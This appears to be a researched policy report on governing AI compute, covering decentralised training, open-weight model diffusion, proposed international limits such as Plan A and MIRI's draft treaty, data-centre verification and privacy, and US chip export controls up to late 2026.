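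Special techniques make it much easier to train a model across separate machines or clusters. In one called DiLoCo, each machine or cluster keeps its own copy of the model, trains alone for up to 500 steps, and only then shares the accumulated changes. This cuts communication 500-fold with a small loss of quality. Developers can also compress the changes, or divide the model so that no participant has to hold all of it. The contributors who trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes synchronising.

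The loss of quality grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result. It still expects much larger runs to be technically feasible. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* claims that there is no "core technical blocker", but Pluralis develops decentralised training and has an interest in saying so.

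Getting enough hardware is harder. The largest decentralised training runs that Epoch AI found in December 2025 used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what frontier runs used. Alexander gave the same figure, 0.1%, in July 2026. Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so the gap should have halved between those dates if both trends continued. At those rates, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

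Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long, and uses two earlier networks to estimate the limit. At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home had enough computing power to perform 2×10^25 operations in 100 days, about the scale of GPT-4's training. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3×10^27 operations, more than any known model has used. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and an AI project would have to find a comparable reward.

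These comparisons support Alexander's claim that nobody will secretly train a frontier model on home computers, but matching an older model could take far fewer devices. Plan A estimates that one model at today's frontier would require 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. If software became three times more efficient each year, matching that model five years later would take 0.02–0.04% of the same devices, or one to two million of the world's five billion. An organiser would struggle to recruit that many in secret, but a popular open project might not need secrecy unless governments banned it.

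Regulators are also unlikely to extend controls to laptops first. By Epoch AI's December 2025 count, no single data centre held as much as 2% of the world's AI computing power, and a significant share of the total may sit idle for long periods. Somebody trying to avoid a rule for large data centres would do better to rent AI chips in many small ones than to use laptops. Regulators who wanted to stop this would look at small data centres and their customers well before they looked at home computers.

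Big companies may spread their training too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate development from community projects. It is much easier to inspect than those projects because each site would still use about as much electricity as a large aluminium smelter.

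### Open-weight models spread faster

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it, and running or modifying it takes far less hardware than training. In the newsletter *The Inference Shift*, medallurgy puts the price of a desktop computer that can run DeepSeek-V3 at $5,600. That figure is only a rough guide, and running a model slowly for one person is much easier than serving thousands. But training DeepSeek-V3 on home computers without special techniques would take at least several thousand years.

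Publication also shortens the delay. Alexander expects open-weight models to match Claude Fable and Mythos, two Anthropic models whose hacking abilities worried the American government, in 6–12 months if trends hold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The two figures are consistent, since most open-weight models are Chinese, although a Chinese company could catch up and keep its model private.

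If an ability costs $100 million to create, it might therefore take three to five years before a model with that ability is cheap to train, but only about a year before one is free to download. While developers keep publishing strong models, controls on training hardware do little to keep those abilities from individuals. A government could stop publication by regulating a few large companies, but it couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded.

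Those models may also improve after release. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, and such models usually do better with more computing time. A user can add that time without a new training run, so a threshold for training would miss the improvement.

### Lowering the threshold

If dangerous capabilities require less computation each year, a government can keep lowering its limit. Scher and colleagues propose a strict agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's executive order, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. It would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities.

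Today, a small unmonitored group could break the approval rule but would have trouble breaking the ban. At the efficiency of the Grok 4 run, 16 H100s would reach the approval limit in two weeks but would need about three and a half years to reach the ban's limit. Some volunteer projects would already need permission, since INTELLECT-1 used about 6×10^22 operations. A network the size of Folding@home could exceed the ban's limit 20 times over.

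However, the limits would have to keep falling. If software became three times more efficient each year, a government that wanted to hold the capability of an unmonitored cluster constant would have to cut the allowance from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one after about two and a half years, and to a fifteenth of one after five. At that point the rule would cover good gaming computers, and Togelius's prediction about personal devices would come true.

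Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by slowing progress in software. Their agreement would prohibit research that contributes to frontier AI or that could undermine verification, and inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the prohibited research. Governments would monitor compliance through whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers. The agreement would keep controls off personal computers by putting these people under surveillance, possibly for decades.

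In the discussion of Plan A, the reader who feared an efficient algorithm wanted to go further and punish researchers for passing on new discoveries. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to the idea if it gained political support. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress but requires companies to publish their research. Another participant preferred to cut the supply of chips sharply and let the algorithms improve, which he thought could gain 15–30 years in many scenarios. This approach would be far less intrusive for researchers, but it depends heavily on the theory that most software gains need large amounts of computing power.

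### Regulating large developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes deciding which developers to regulate based on the company rather than its models. For example, a law could cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The law would address the company's activities as a whole, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it tests for dangerous behaviour.

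They argue that thresholds for training computation are already a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's small o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10^26 operations needed to fall under SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill. The measurement is also open to dispute, because a regulator must decide whether to count the computation that produced artificial training data, or the parts of a run that failed and had to restart. Companies could use these ambiguities to stay just below the threshold, and regulators might respond with more intrusive audits of training.

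A spending threshold avoids most of this. Unlike a computation threshold, it also doesn't cover more people as training gets cheaper, which limits the surveillance needed to enforce it. A hobbyist who trains a powerful model for $2,000 would be far below a $1 billion threshold. Companies might divide their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already deal with similar tricks in banking and labour law, and there are few companies to watch.

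The same property means the rule would miss a dangerous model from a small developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this objection and say they have no very good answer to it. They write that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, strict rules on using and possessing such models might become necessary, but would pose "serious risks to personal liberty". They also doubt that those rules would work for long without close international cooperation.

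Developer-based regulation leaves personal computing alone as long as the worst risks come from the leading companies. A later government could still add possession rules, but developer-based regulation wouldn't have given it a list of chip owners or cloud customers to start from.

### Treating control as temporary

The remaining option is to accept that dangerous abilities will eventually spread and use the delay to prepare. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, using frontier models for part of the defence. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, similarly says that open-weight models prevent concentrations of power but require strong defences against misuse.

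This approach needs no monitoring of personal computers. It also makes imperfect controls worth having, because a rule that delays a capability by three years gives defenders that time to prepare, even if everyone has the capability in the fourth. During the delay, defenders can study the danger in the leading companies' models. They can also use those models to find and fix software weaknesses that hackers could exploit. To protect against biological weapons, governments can secure DNA synthesis, as Howard and Bostrom suggest.

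The delay before a capability spreads beyond large data centres is uncertain, and the defences take time to build. If software gains are 2× a year, a $100 million capability would take more than six years to become affordable to a university laboratory. At 10× a year, it would take less than three. If the developer publishes the weights, the delay may be close to zero. A government that hadn't finished its defences by then would be under strong pressure to try the possession rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan fear, even though copies of the model would already be on private computers.

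## What do proposals for international AI limits ask governments to monitor?

Two detailed proposals, the AI Futures Project's Plan A and MIRI's draft agreement, would have the United States and China slow AI development together. Neither government trusts the other, so most of the monitoring in both plans is meant to prove to each that the other is keeping to the limits. The monitoring is therefore aimed mainly at a foreign state, but the chips belong to companies, whose customers use them for tasks ranging from homework to drug research.

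### Accounting for the chips

Plan A starts with the supply chain. The two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to the factories to check. A buyer such as Google would need further permission to resell its chips, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Governments would also have to find the chips already sold. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander writes that most are in data centres too large to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project expects investigators to find 98.5% of existing chips this way. Owners would then move them to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where the other country's auditors could inspect them.

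The remaining 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold so far would be about 300,000, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in five weeks if somebody could secretly bring them all together. Plan A assumes that each government will cheat as much as it can. Alexander reports an estimate that a hidden project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A commenter under Zvi's post, who appears to have worked on the plan's modelling, gave a covert project around a 10% chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040. Accepting that some chips will be missed limits the surveillance, because governments would have to search many more premises to find every chip.

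Under the plan, data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, cryptographic software in the chips would let either government shut the chips down at any time. Cruder off-switches would be used until that software was ready. The plan calls this standoff "mutually assured compute destruction", because a government that shut down its rival's chips would expect the same in return.

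Under the proposal in *Introducing Plan A*, monitoring would grow as AI became more capable. By the mid-2030s, guards would search people entering and leaving the data centres for USB drives. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch the most capable AIs and refer anything suspicious to human monitors. Governments would also confine AI-assisted industrial growth to special economic zones, which all the parties would monitor heavily. The zones would bring many more companies and workers under inspection, and because they are part of the plan, this would not require anyone to repurpose the chip controls.

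Other provisions would spread power among more companies and countries. After 2030, when the ban on new open-weight models began, companies would have to publish the research behind their models so that any company with the same computing power could build something comparable. Countries that joined would receive a share of the computing power. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leading laboratory. Customers could then leave a company that misused their data, but they could no longer download the newest models and run them on their own hardware.

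### What would happen to users' data?

Plan A also calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, meaning that companies would not store what people ask or what the AI answers. Alexander considers this an improvement on the present, when a company's staff can read an alarming conversation and debate whether to call the police.

The protection is thin, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique that its author posted to an online forum. It describes optical taps, devices that copy the signals in a data centre's fibre-optic cables, which would make nearly all AI activity physically available to governments as readable text. It also reports that Plan A would cap the computing power available under each level of privacy:

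- 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer AI with zero data retention
- 100 million for a "probabilistic" version, which presumably keeps some of the data
- 100 billion with no such protection

If the world used all of this capacity, full zero retention would cover about a millionth of it. Much of the rest would presumably run research and factories, so more than a millionth of private conversations would be protected. But the critique points out that the protected AIs would also be comparatively weak. Someone who wanted the best available advice on running a business or a political campaign would have to use a system that could keep records.

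The commenter under Zvi's post wrote that a covert project would struggle to use the most capable legal AIs for its research because of "inference monitoring", which means checking what people use a trained model to do. Some monitoring of users would therefore help to enforce the deal.

An AI Futures Project author nevertheless replied to the critique that Plan A would "still work OK" without the open-weight ban and with much more zero-retention capacity. This is a substantial concession, since those two provisions matter most for privacy. The extra zero-retention capacity is compatible with inference monitoring only if it goes to AIs too weak to help a secret project, or if an automatic filter catches dangerous requests before the data is deleted. A commenter in the same discussion suggested such a filter, which would warn users when it was about to keep their data.

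The author also argued that surveillance would be worse under every alternative the project had considered except a full shutdown of AI development, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would see less of how they trained it. When another commenter pointed out that the US government can in theory already see such data, someone replied that it must now compel a company to hand over recorded conversations and justify its suspicion of wrongdoing. The government could lie about its reason, but Plan A would give it access through the hardware without having to ask. This difference matters where courts or companies resist such requests.

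Governments could also drop the privacy promise and keep everything else. Plan A includes elaborate threats to stop either country from leaving the deal but, according to the critique, nothing comparable to make them honour zero data retention. One commenter doubted that China would agree to Plan A when it could ask for the same plan without the privacy rules. The author accepted that governments might switch to a more authoritarian version, but said the same was true of the other plans. That is a fair reply about governments' intentions, but a government that had already installed taps would have much less left to build.

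### Can inspectors check a data centre without reading its data?

How much privacy people would lose depends heavily on how the inspections work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that governments could probably verify compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme it describes, data centres would install narrow-purpose verification hardware, and countries would jointly check a separate data centre that could analyse confidential records without exposing them.

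The Oxford report covers a wide range of methods, some built into chips and others using separate equipment. It also discusses verifiable confidential computing, which keeps data secret while a computer processes it and lets outsiders verify this. The report describes strict governance of even one stage of AI production as useful, so inspectors might not need to use these methods everywhere.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* gives a more detailed design, which would work roughly as follows:

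1. Network taps record the data that passes between the chips.
2. The inspecting country receives only a signed hash of each record. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the record, which doesn't reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them.
3. The data centre's operator keeps the readable records.
4. The inspecting country later chooses a random sample. The operator loads those records into a secure system, which checks them and releases an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand.

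With this design, foreign inspectors could check a training run without reading customers' conversations. That would address much of the critics' complaint about taps that produce readable text. However, the operator would have to keep the records for as long as inspectors might ask for them, which conflicts with zero data retention, and its own government could demand them in the meantime. A short deadline for inspectors' requests would reduce that risk but make old violations harder to investigate.

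Privacy also depends on what inspectors want to know. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, lists several possible goals, including telling training from inference, confirming that a data centre runs only approved models, and confirming that nobody uses those models for a forbidden purpose. To check the purpose, the secure system has to analyse users' requests, even if it reports only "yes" or "no" to the inspectors.

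Governments could avoid some of these checks by limiting what the hardware can do. Under *Article VII* of a related draft treaty, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an international agency could restrict how quickly chips exchange data. A data centre with slow connections could run existing models but would be poorly suited to training new ones. Inspectors could then check the equipment without examining users' data. However, the restriction would also hinder some permitted work that needs fast connections.

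Most of this technology is not ready. Alexander expects Plan A's monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. Friedman is less optimistic and notes that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Until the technology is ready, governments would have to rely on human inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that governments could begin physical inspections immediately if they had access to the data centres. The first years of a deal would probably be the most intrusive, at least for the companies, because human inspectors see more than a well-designed verification system would disclose.

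### From chips to researchers

MIRI's draft agreement is stricter than Plan A and could last for decades. It would stay in force until, for example, researchers had succeeded for years at making AI systems act as people intend. The United States and China would lead an Executive Council, and Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join because of both incentives and pressure.

Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would affect owners much smaller than the operators of the giant data centres where Plan A expects to find most chips. Two ordinary AI servers can hold 16 H100s, so a university department or a small company could exceed the limit. Electricity records would reveal a large data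 centre but probably not two servers in an office, so investigators would depend more on sales records and informants.

Once inspectors found the chips, they would first check whether the owner was training new models or running existing ones. Under Article IV of the related treaty, a country that discovered a training run above the limit would have to stop it, report it to the international agency, and get the agency's approval before letting it resume. Two-thirds of the Executive Council could allow exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Training runs below 10^22 operations would need no approval or oversight, so most students and hobbyists could continue training small models.

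The restrictions on research would affect people more directly. Scher and colleagues would treat an unapproved method in a monitored training run as evidence that someone had done forbidden research. But inspectors would find the method only if someone used it in such a run, so a researcher could still develop an idea on paper or test it in a run too small to require approval without being detected.

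In those cases, governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Few people have the necessary skills, which makes this more practical and spares the general public from monitoring, but officials would need to know who these people were and keep the list current as students graduated and employees changed jobs. AI researchers can also do much of the forbidden work with a laptop and a few conversations, so gathering intelligence on it would often mean finding out what they read and write, and whom they talk to.

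The agreement would also support the American and Chinese governments' independent efforts to verify compliance. An American researcher might therefore attract the attention of Chinese intelligence as well as the American authorities, and both would have a recognised reason for their interest. Scher and colleagues say governments should keep the restrictions as narrow as possible and draw on their experience with nuclear and chemical weapons research. That experience is an imperfect guide because forbidden AI research may need no rare material or special laboratory.

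Plan A avoids this by requiring companies to publish their research. In the AI Futures Project discussion, the reader who wanted to punish the spread of new discoveries also proposed limiting advanced knowledge to people with security clearances, after the government had investigated their private lives and checked that they were not political extremists. Another participant objected that both governments would then know any extremely efficient algorithm researchers found, and each could secretly run it. The restrictions might therefore make the deal less stable while placing researchers under close surveillance. Publication is also risky, because everyone else would learn the algorithm too.

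### Would governments keep to the deal?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how governments would see each other's AI work but not how they would settle disagreements about it. In one of the plan's examples, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban this, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. The critique says that an international agreement should limit such contests of power, as the World Trade Organization's dispute-settlement procedure is supposed to.

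One Plan A author replied that the project would gladly adopt any better procedure someone proposed, and that open research combined with the threat of a mutual shutdown would still be better than the current situation. The critic answered that nuclear deterrence is different because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas no instrument can detect that an AI project has become dangerous, and experts would disagree about the signs. A government might therefore shut down its rival's chips by mistake or to gain some unrelated advantage. Unclear evidence would also tempt each side to demand more data, so a deal without agreed standards of proof could become more intrusive over time.

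Friedman thinks the problem is the bargain itself. Monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule, but it gives the country no reason to stay in the deal when its leaders or its relative power change. China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. He also doubts that verification can ever be "trustless", as its supporters call it. Each country would have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, and the inspectors, who might be spies. The UN weapons inspections in Iraq raised the same fear. The hashes would protect the data from foreign inspectors, but they couldn't stop the inspectors from looking around the building.

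Supporters of Plan A accept much of this. Friedman reports that its authors' individual estimates of the chance that it happens range from 3% to 15%, and that they see a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. *Introducing Plan A* cites the short life of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a reason to finish the work within a decade or two. Zvi, who doesn't endorse the plan as written, replies to pessimists that many treaties looked impossible until both sides had enough to gain.

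If the deal collapsed, the foreign inspectors would leave, but each government could keep the list of chip owners and the taps in its own country. Plan A relies on foreign access and public information to discourage governments from abusing the system, and those safeguards would probably disappear before the equipment did. Friedman prefers to start with narrower measures, such as having governments notify each other of large projects, allow limited access to declared civilian data centres and run joint tests for specific catastrophic capabilities. These would leave much less surveillance in place if the deal failed, but they would do less to stop a government from cheating.

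### Which proposals reach individuals?

A milder treaty could monitor only companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes strict oversight of developers above a threshold of computing power. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise audits of their models, information security and management. These audits would not inherently require a register of researchers or a record of what customers ask. Plan A and the MIRI agreement go further, as the following table shows.

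| Who is watched | Data collected | Who holds it | Threshold | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: chip factories, buyers and data centres | Chip sales and locations, training runs, proof of the code in use | Auditors from both countries; basic training facts are public | All AI chips, of which the plan expects to find 98.5% | Either government can halt the chips |
| Plan A: users of AI | Requests and answers that pass through monitored data centres | The operator, with possible government access through taps | Use outside the zero-retention limits | Human monitors review suspicious AI activity |
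| Scher and colleagues: chip owners and developers | Chip locations, chip use and training methods | National governments and the coalition's inspectors | Over 16 H100-equivalents, or training above 10^22 operations | Halt the run; then sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project |
| Scher and colleagues: researchers | Interviews, reports from whistleblowers and intelligence | National governments | Any restricted research, on any hardware | Domestic legal penalties, and pressure on states that permit the research |

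Plan A places its legal duties on companies but would also affect their customers. How much depends on the design of the taps and the limits on zero data retention. MIRI's agreement would deliberately monitor individual researchers, and its search for chips could also reach small organisations. However, it might require less information about ordinary users because it would freeze AI at roughly its present level. Once inspectors had confirmed that a data centre was only running existing models, they could often skip checking what people did with them. Plan A would allow AI to become much more capable, and governments would have more reason to check how people used permitted models as those models became more able to help someone build a dangerous one.

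## What controls on the AI chip supply chain already exist, and why were they adopted?

Some of the controls that critics feared from Plan A already apply to American chips sold abroad. The United States began restricting exports of AI chips in October 2022. By November 2026 sellers had to find out who owned the customers of foreign data centres, and Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported chips. These measures are all based on export-control law, although some AI safety groups support them.

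### From shipments to customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which sensitive goods need an export licence. Its rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). BIS tightened the controls a year later. It said that both rounds were meant to stop China from buying or making advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

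Chips can pass through other countries, however, and customers can use them from anywhere. Lennart Heim, one of the researchers who proposed governing AI through computing power, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company can connect to a data centre in Malaysia instead of keeping AI chips in its own basement. BIS extended the controls to more countries in 2023, notably the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and many reports of smuggling and offshore data centres followed. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the list of controlled goods. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described that round as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its chip industry.

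The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two more rules in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. One of them, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gave chip factories and packaging companies new procedures for checking orders. A factory must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless, for example, BIS has approved the processor's designer.

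The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided countries into tiers, required licences for AI chips worldwide and controlled the export of some model weights. According to Fortune (2025), it was meant to stop China from getting the technology through third countries. Six months earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported on an "underground network" that carried Nvidia chips into China, partly through sellers in Singapore.

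The Diffusion Rule never operated. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it, including the control on model weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Was Alexander right about January 2026?

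Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the Trump administration "quietly enacted" five chip controls in January 2026 that people would have called dystopian if Plan A had included them. He is referring to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Summaries by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Council on Foreign Relations and JD Supra's legal commentary *A Mixed Bag of Chips* show that he is broadly right about the kind of conditions the rule imposes but overstates several.

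| Alexander's description | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers run bank-style identity checks on their customers | The exporter verifies that the recipient is not a military user, and lists any remote users from China, Russia and six other places |
| Chipmakers prove that those customers check their own customers | The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening customers |
| Customers certify that they won't disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the US government | The exporter verifies that the user will not transfer the weights to unauthorised users |
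| Chipmakers certify the physical security of their customers' customers | The user must have a plan for physically protecting the chips |
| An outside laboratory tests all the chips | An independent laboratory in the United States tests a representative sample of every shipment |

The list also omits that the conditions apply only to companies seeking a licence to sell certain chips to China or Macau. An American company buying the same chips for use at home doesn't have to meet them. The rule also made sales to China and Macau easier, because BIS agreed to consider applications case by case for chips below set limits on speed and memory, such as Nvidia's H200. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that permitting these sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Alexander's claim that the conditions are a substantial fraction of the way to Plan A's chip regulations seems too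 strong, since Plan A would register every buyer of AI chips in both countries.

The license conditions may not achieve much either. IAPS, a think tank that works on risks from advanced AI, concluded in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that BIS would have "almost zero leverage" once the chips reached China, because Chinese companies would have to enforce the conditions on themselves.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

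The January conditions covered chips that went to China but did little about Chinese companies that rented chips elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed those rentals in an interim final rule, meaning one that applies while the public can still comment on it. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this unusual attribution as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule at all.

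The rule uses a unit called total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, BIS takes the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The rule's threshold is 12,000,000 TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

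That is about 750 H100s, which would cost some $30 million. For a company outside the United States that runs a data centre, the rule works as follows:

1. Before shipping chips, the seller finds out whether the data centre will provide computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.
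2. The seller obtains and keeps records of the data centre's own customer checks, which must cover direct and indirect ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller has to resolve this warning sign before going ahead, according to the National Law Review (2026). WilmerHale reads the rule more strictly and says that the seller is then presumed to know of a violation.
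3. If the restricted customers would receive more than 12 million TPP, the seller needs a licence. The total includes other data centres that share work with the first as a single system.
4. After delivery, the duty also falls on whoever holds the chips. A data centre that later decides to serve restricted customers above the threshold needs permission from BIS, even if it had no part in importing the chips.
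5. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

The threshold is low for a rule whose stated purpose is to stop companies in these countries from training advanced AI. At the efficiency of the Grok 4 run, 750 H100s would need about a year and a half to match the computation used to train GPT-4, and 37 years to match that used for Grok 4. WilmerHale notes that even the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence. But the threshold is nearly fifty times the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft agreement would allow outside monitored facilities, and far more than any hobbyist rents.

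Data centres may still have to check much smaller customers. WilmerHale describes the threshold as counting all the access that restricted companies receive at a site. On that reading, a hundred Chinese start-ups renting eight H100s each would together exceed it, and the operator can't calculate the total without knowing who owns each customer. Indirect access also counts, so a permitted customer that trains a model for a Chinese company may make the data centre subject to the rule. Sellers therefore have a reason to ask about their customers' customers, and sometimes about those customers' own clients.

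One exception depends on what the chips are used for. A data centre needs no licence under this control if restricted companies use its computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must not generate new content. Claiming the exception truthfully requires knowing what the customer is running, although a contract and a description of the software might be enough. The National Law Review and WilmerHale describe no duty to read customers' data.

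The rule also requires licences for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion higher there. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The report lists the parties, their ultimate parent companies, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP and the quantity. These reports contain some of the information a chip registry would, but they record shipments and do not appear to track individual chips by serial number.

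The controls also burden customers who have done nothing wrong. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer supplier with a hub in Malaysia, supports extra safeguards but told a trade publication that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He also worried about vilifying a whole region (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

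It is unclear whether BIS had the power to do all this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control goods, software and technology. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, since the provider doesn't send the customer any of these. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether the 2018 act supports every part of the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". BIS's legal case is strongest for regulating the shipment of a chip and weakest for regulating the later rental of that chip by one foreign company to another.

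### The bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this dispute. It would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled chips if their use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not passed it when NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* appeared in November.

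This bill could extend export controls to data centres inside the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the bill is meant to cover some foreign access to computers hosted in America, and that implementing it would require more know-your-customer checks. A cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, or at least all the large ones. The institute sees a broader change from blocking shipments to managing how computing power is accumulated and used over time. Managing use takes a continuing flow of information, because a border check can't show who will be using a chip two years later.

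The Chip Security Act is meant to curb chip smuggling. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been diverted to a forbidden destination. It could be software, firmware or hardware that verifies the chip's location, or it could be periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would choose, so the bill wouldn't necessarily require a tracker in every chip.

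Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks the bill is too weak and worries that powerful AI may arrive before some of its deadlines. Predictable inspections give smugglers a chance to move the evidence, so Rehman wants random or short-notice visits like those used for nuclear sites. Surprise visits would probably catch more smugglers but would also be more intrusive for honest buyers.

Neither bill was law on 4 December 2026, but the Chip Security Act was close. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying Politico, reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding several chip measures to the annual defence bill, the first time he had signalled support for them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* says his was the last approval the measures needed from congressional leaders.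 The measures had also survived the talks that reconcile the House and Senate versions of the bill, which is when the White House typically lobbies for final changes. The defence bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

Eastland names two other measures in the package. The Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. The AI Overwatch Act would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and would also restrict remote access by Chinese AI companies. She does not list the Remote Access Security Act, so Congress may adopt some of its provisions through another bill.

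### Nvidia's own controls

Without waiting for Congress to act, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of those in use. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that products were still where they were permitted to be, and would apply the new remote-access rule worldwide. It supported legislation to give that rule a firm legal basis.

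This was a considerable change, because Nvidia and other chip companies had previously argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. NDTV Profit had already reported that Nvidia would stop selling to buyers who rented more than half of their processors to Chinese companies. This limit matches an older rule that requires exporters to get a licence if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

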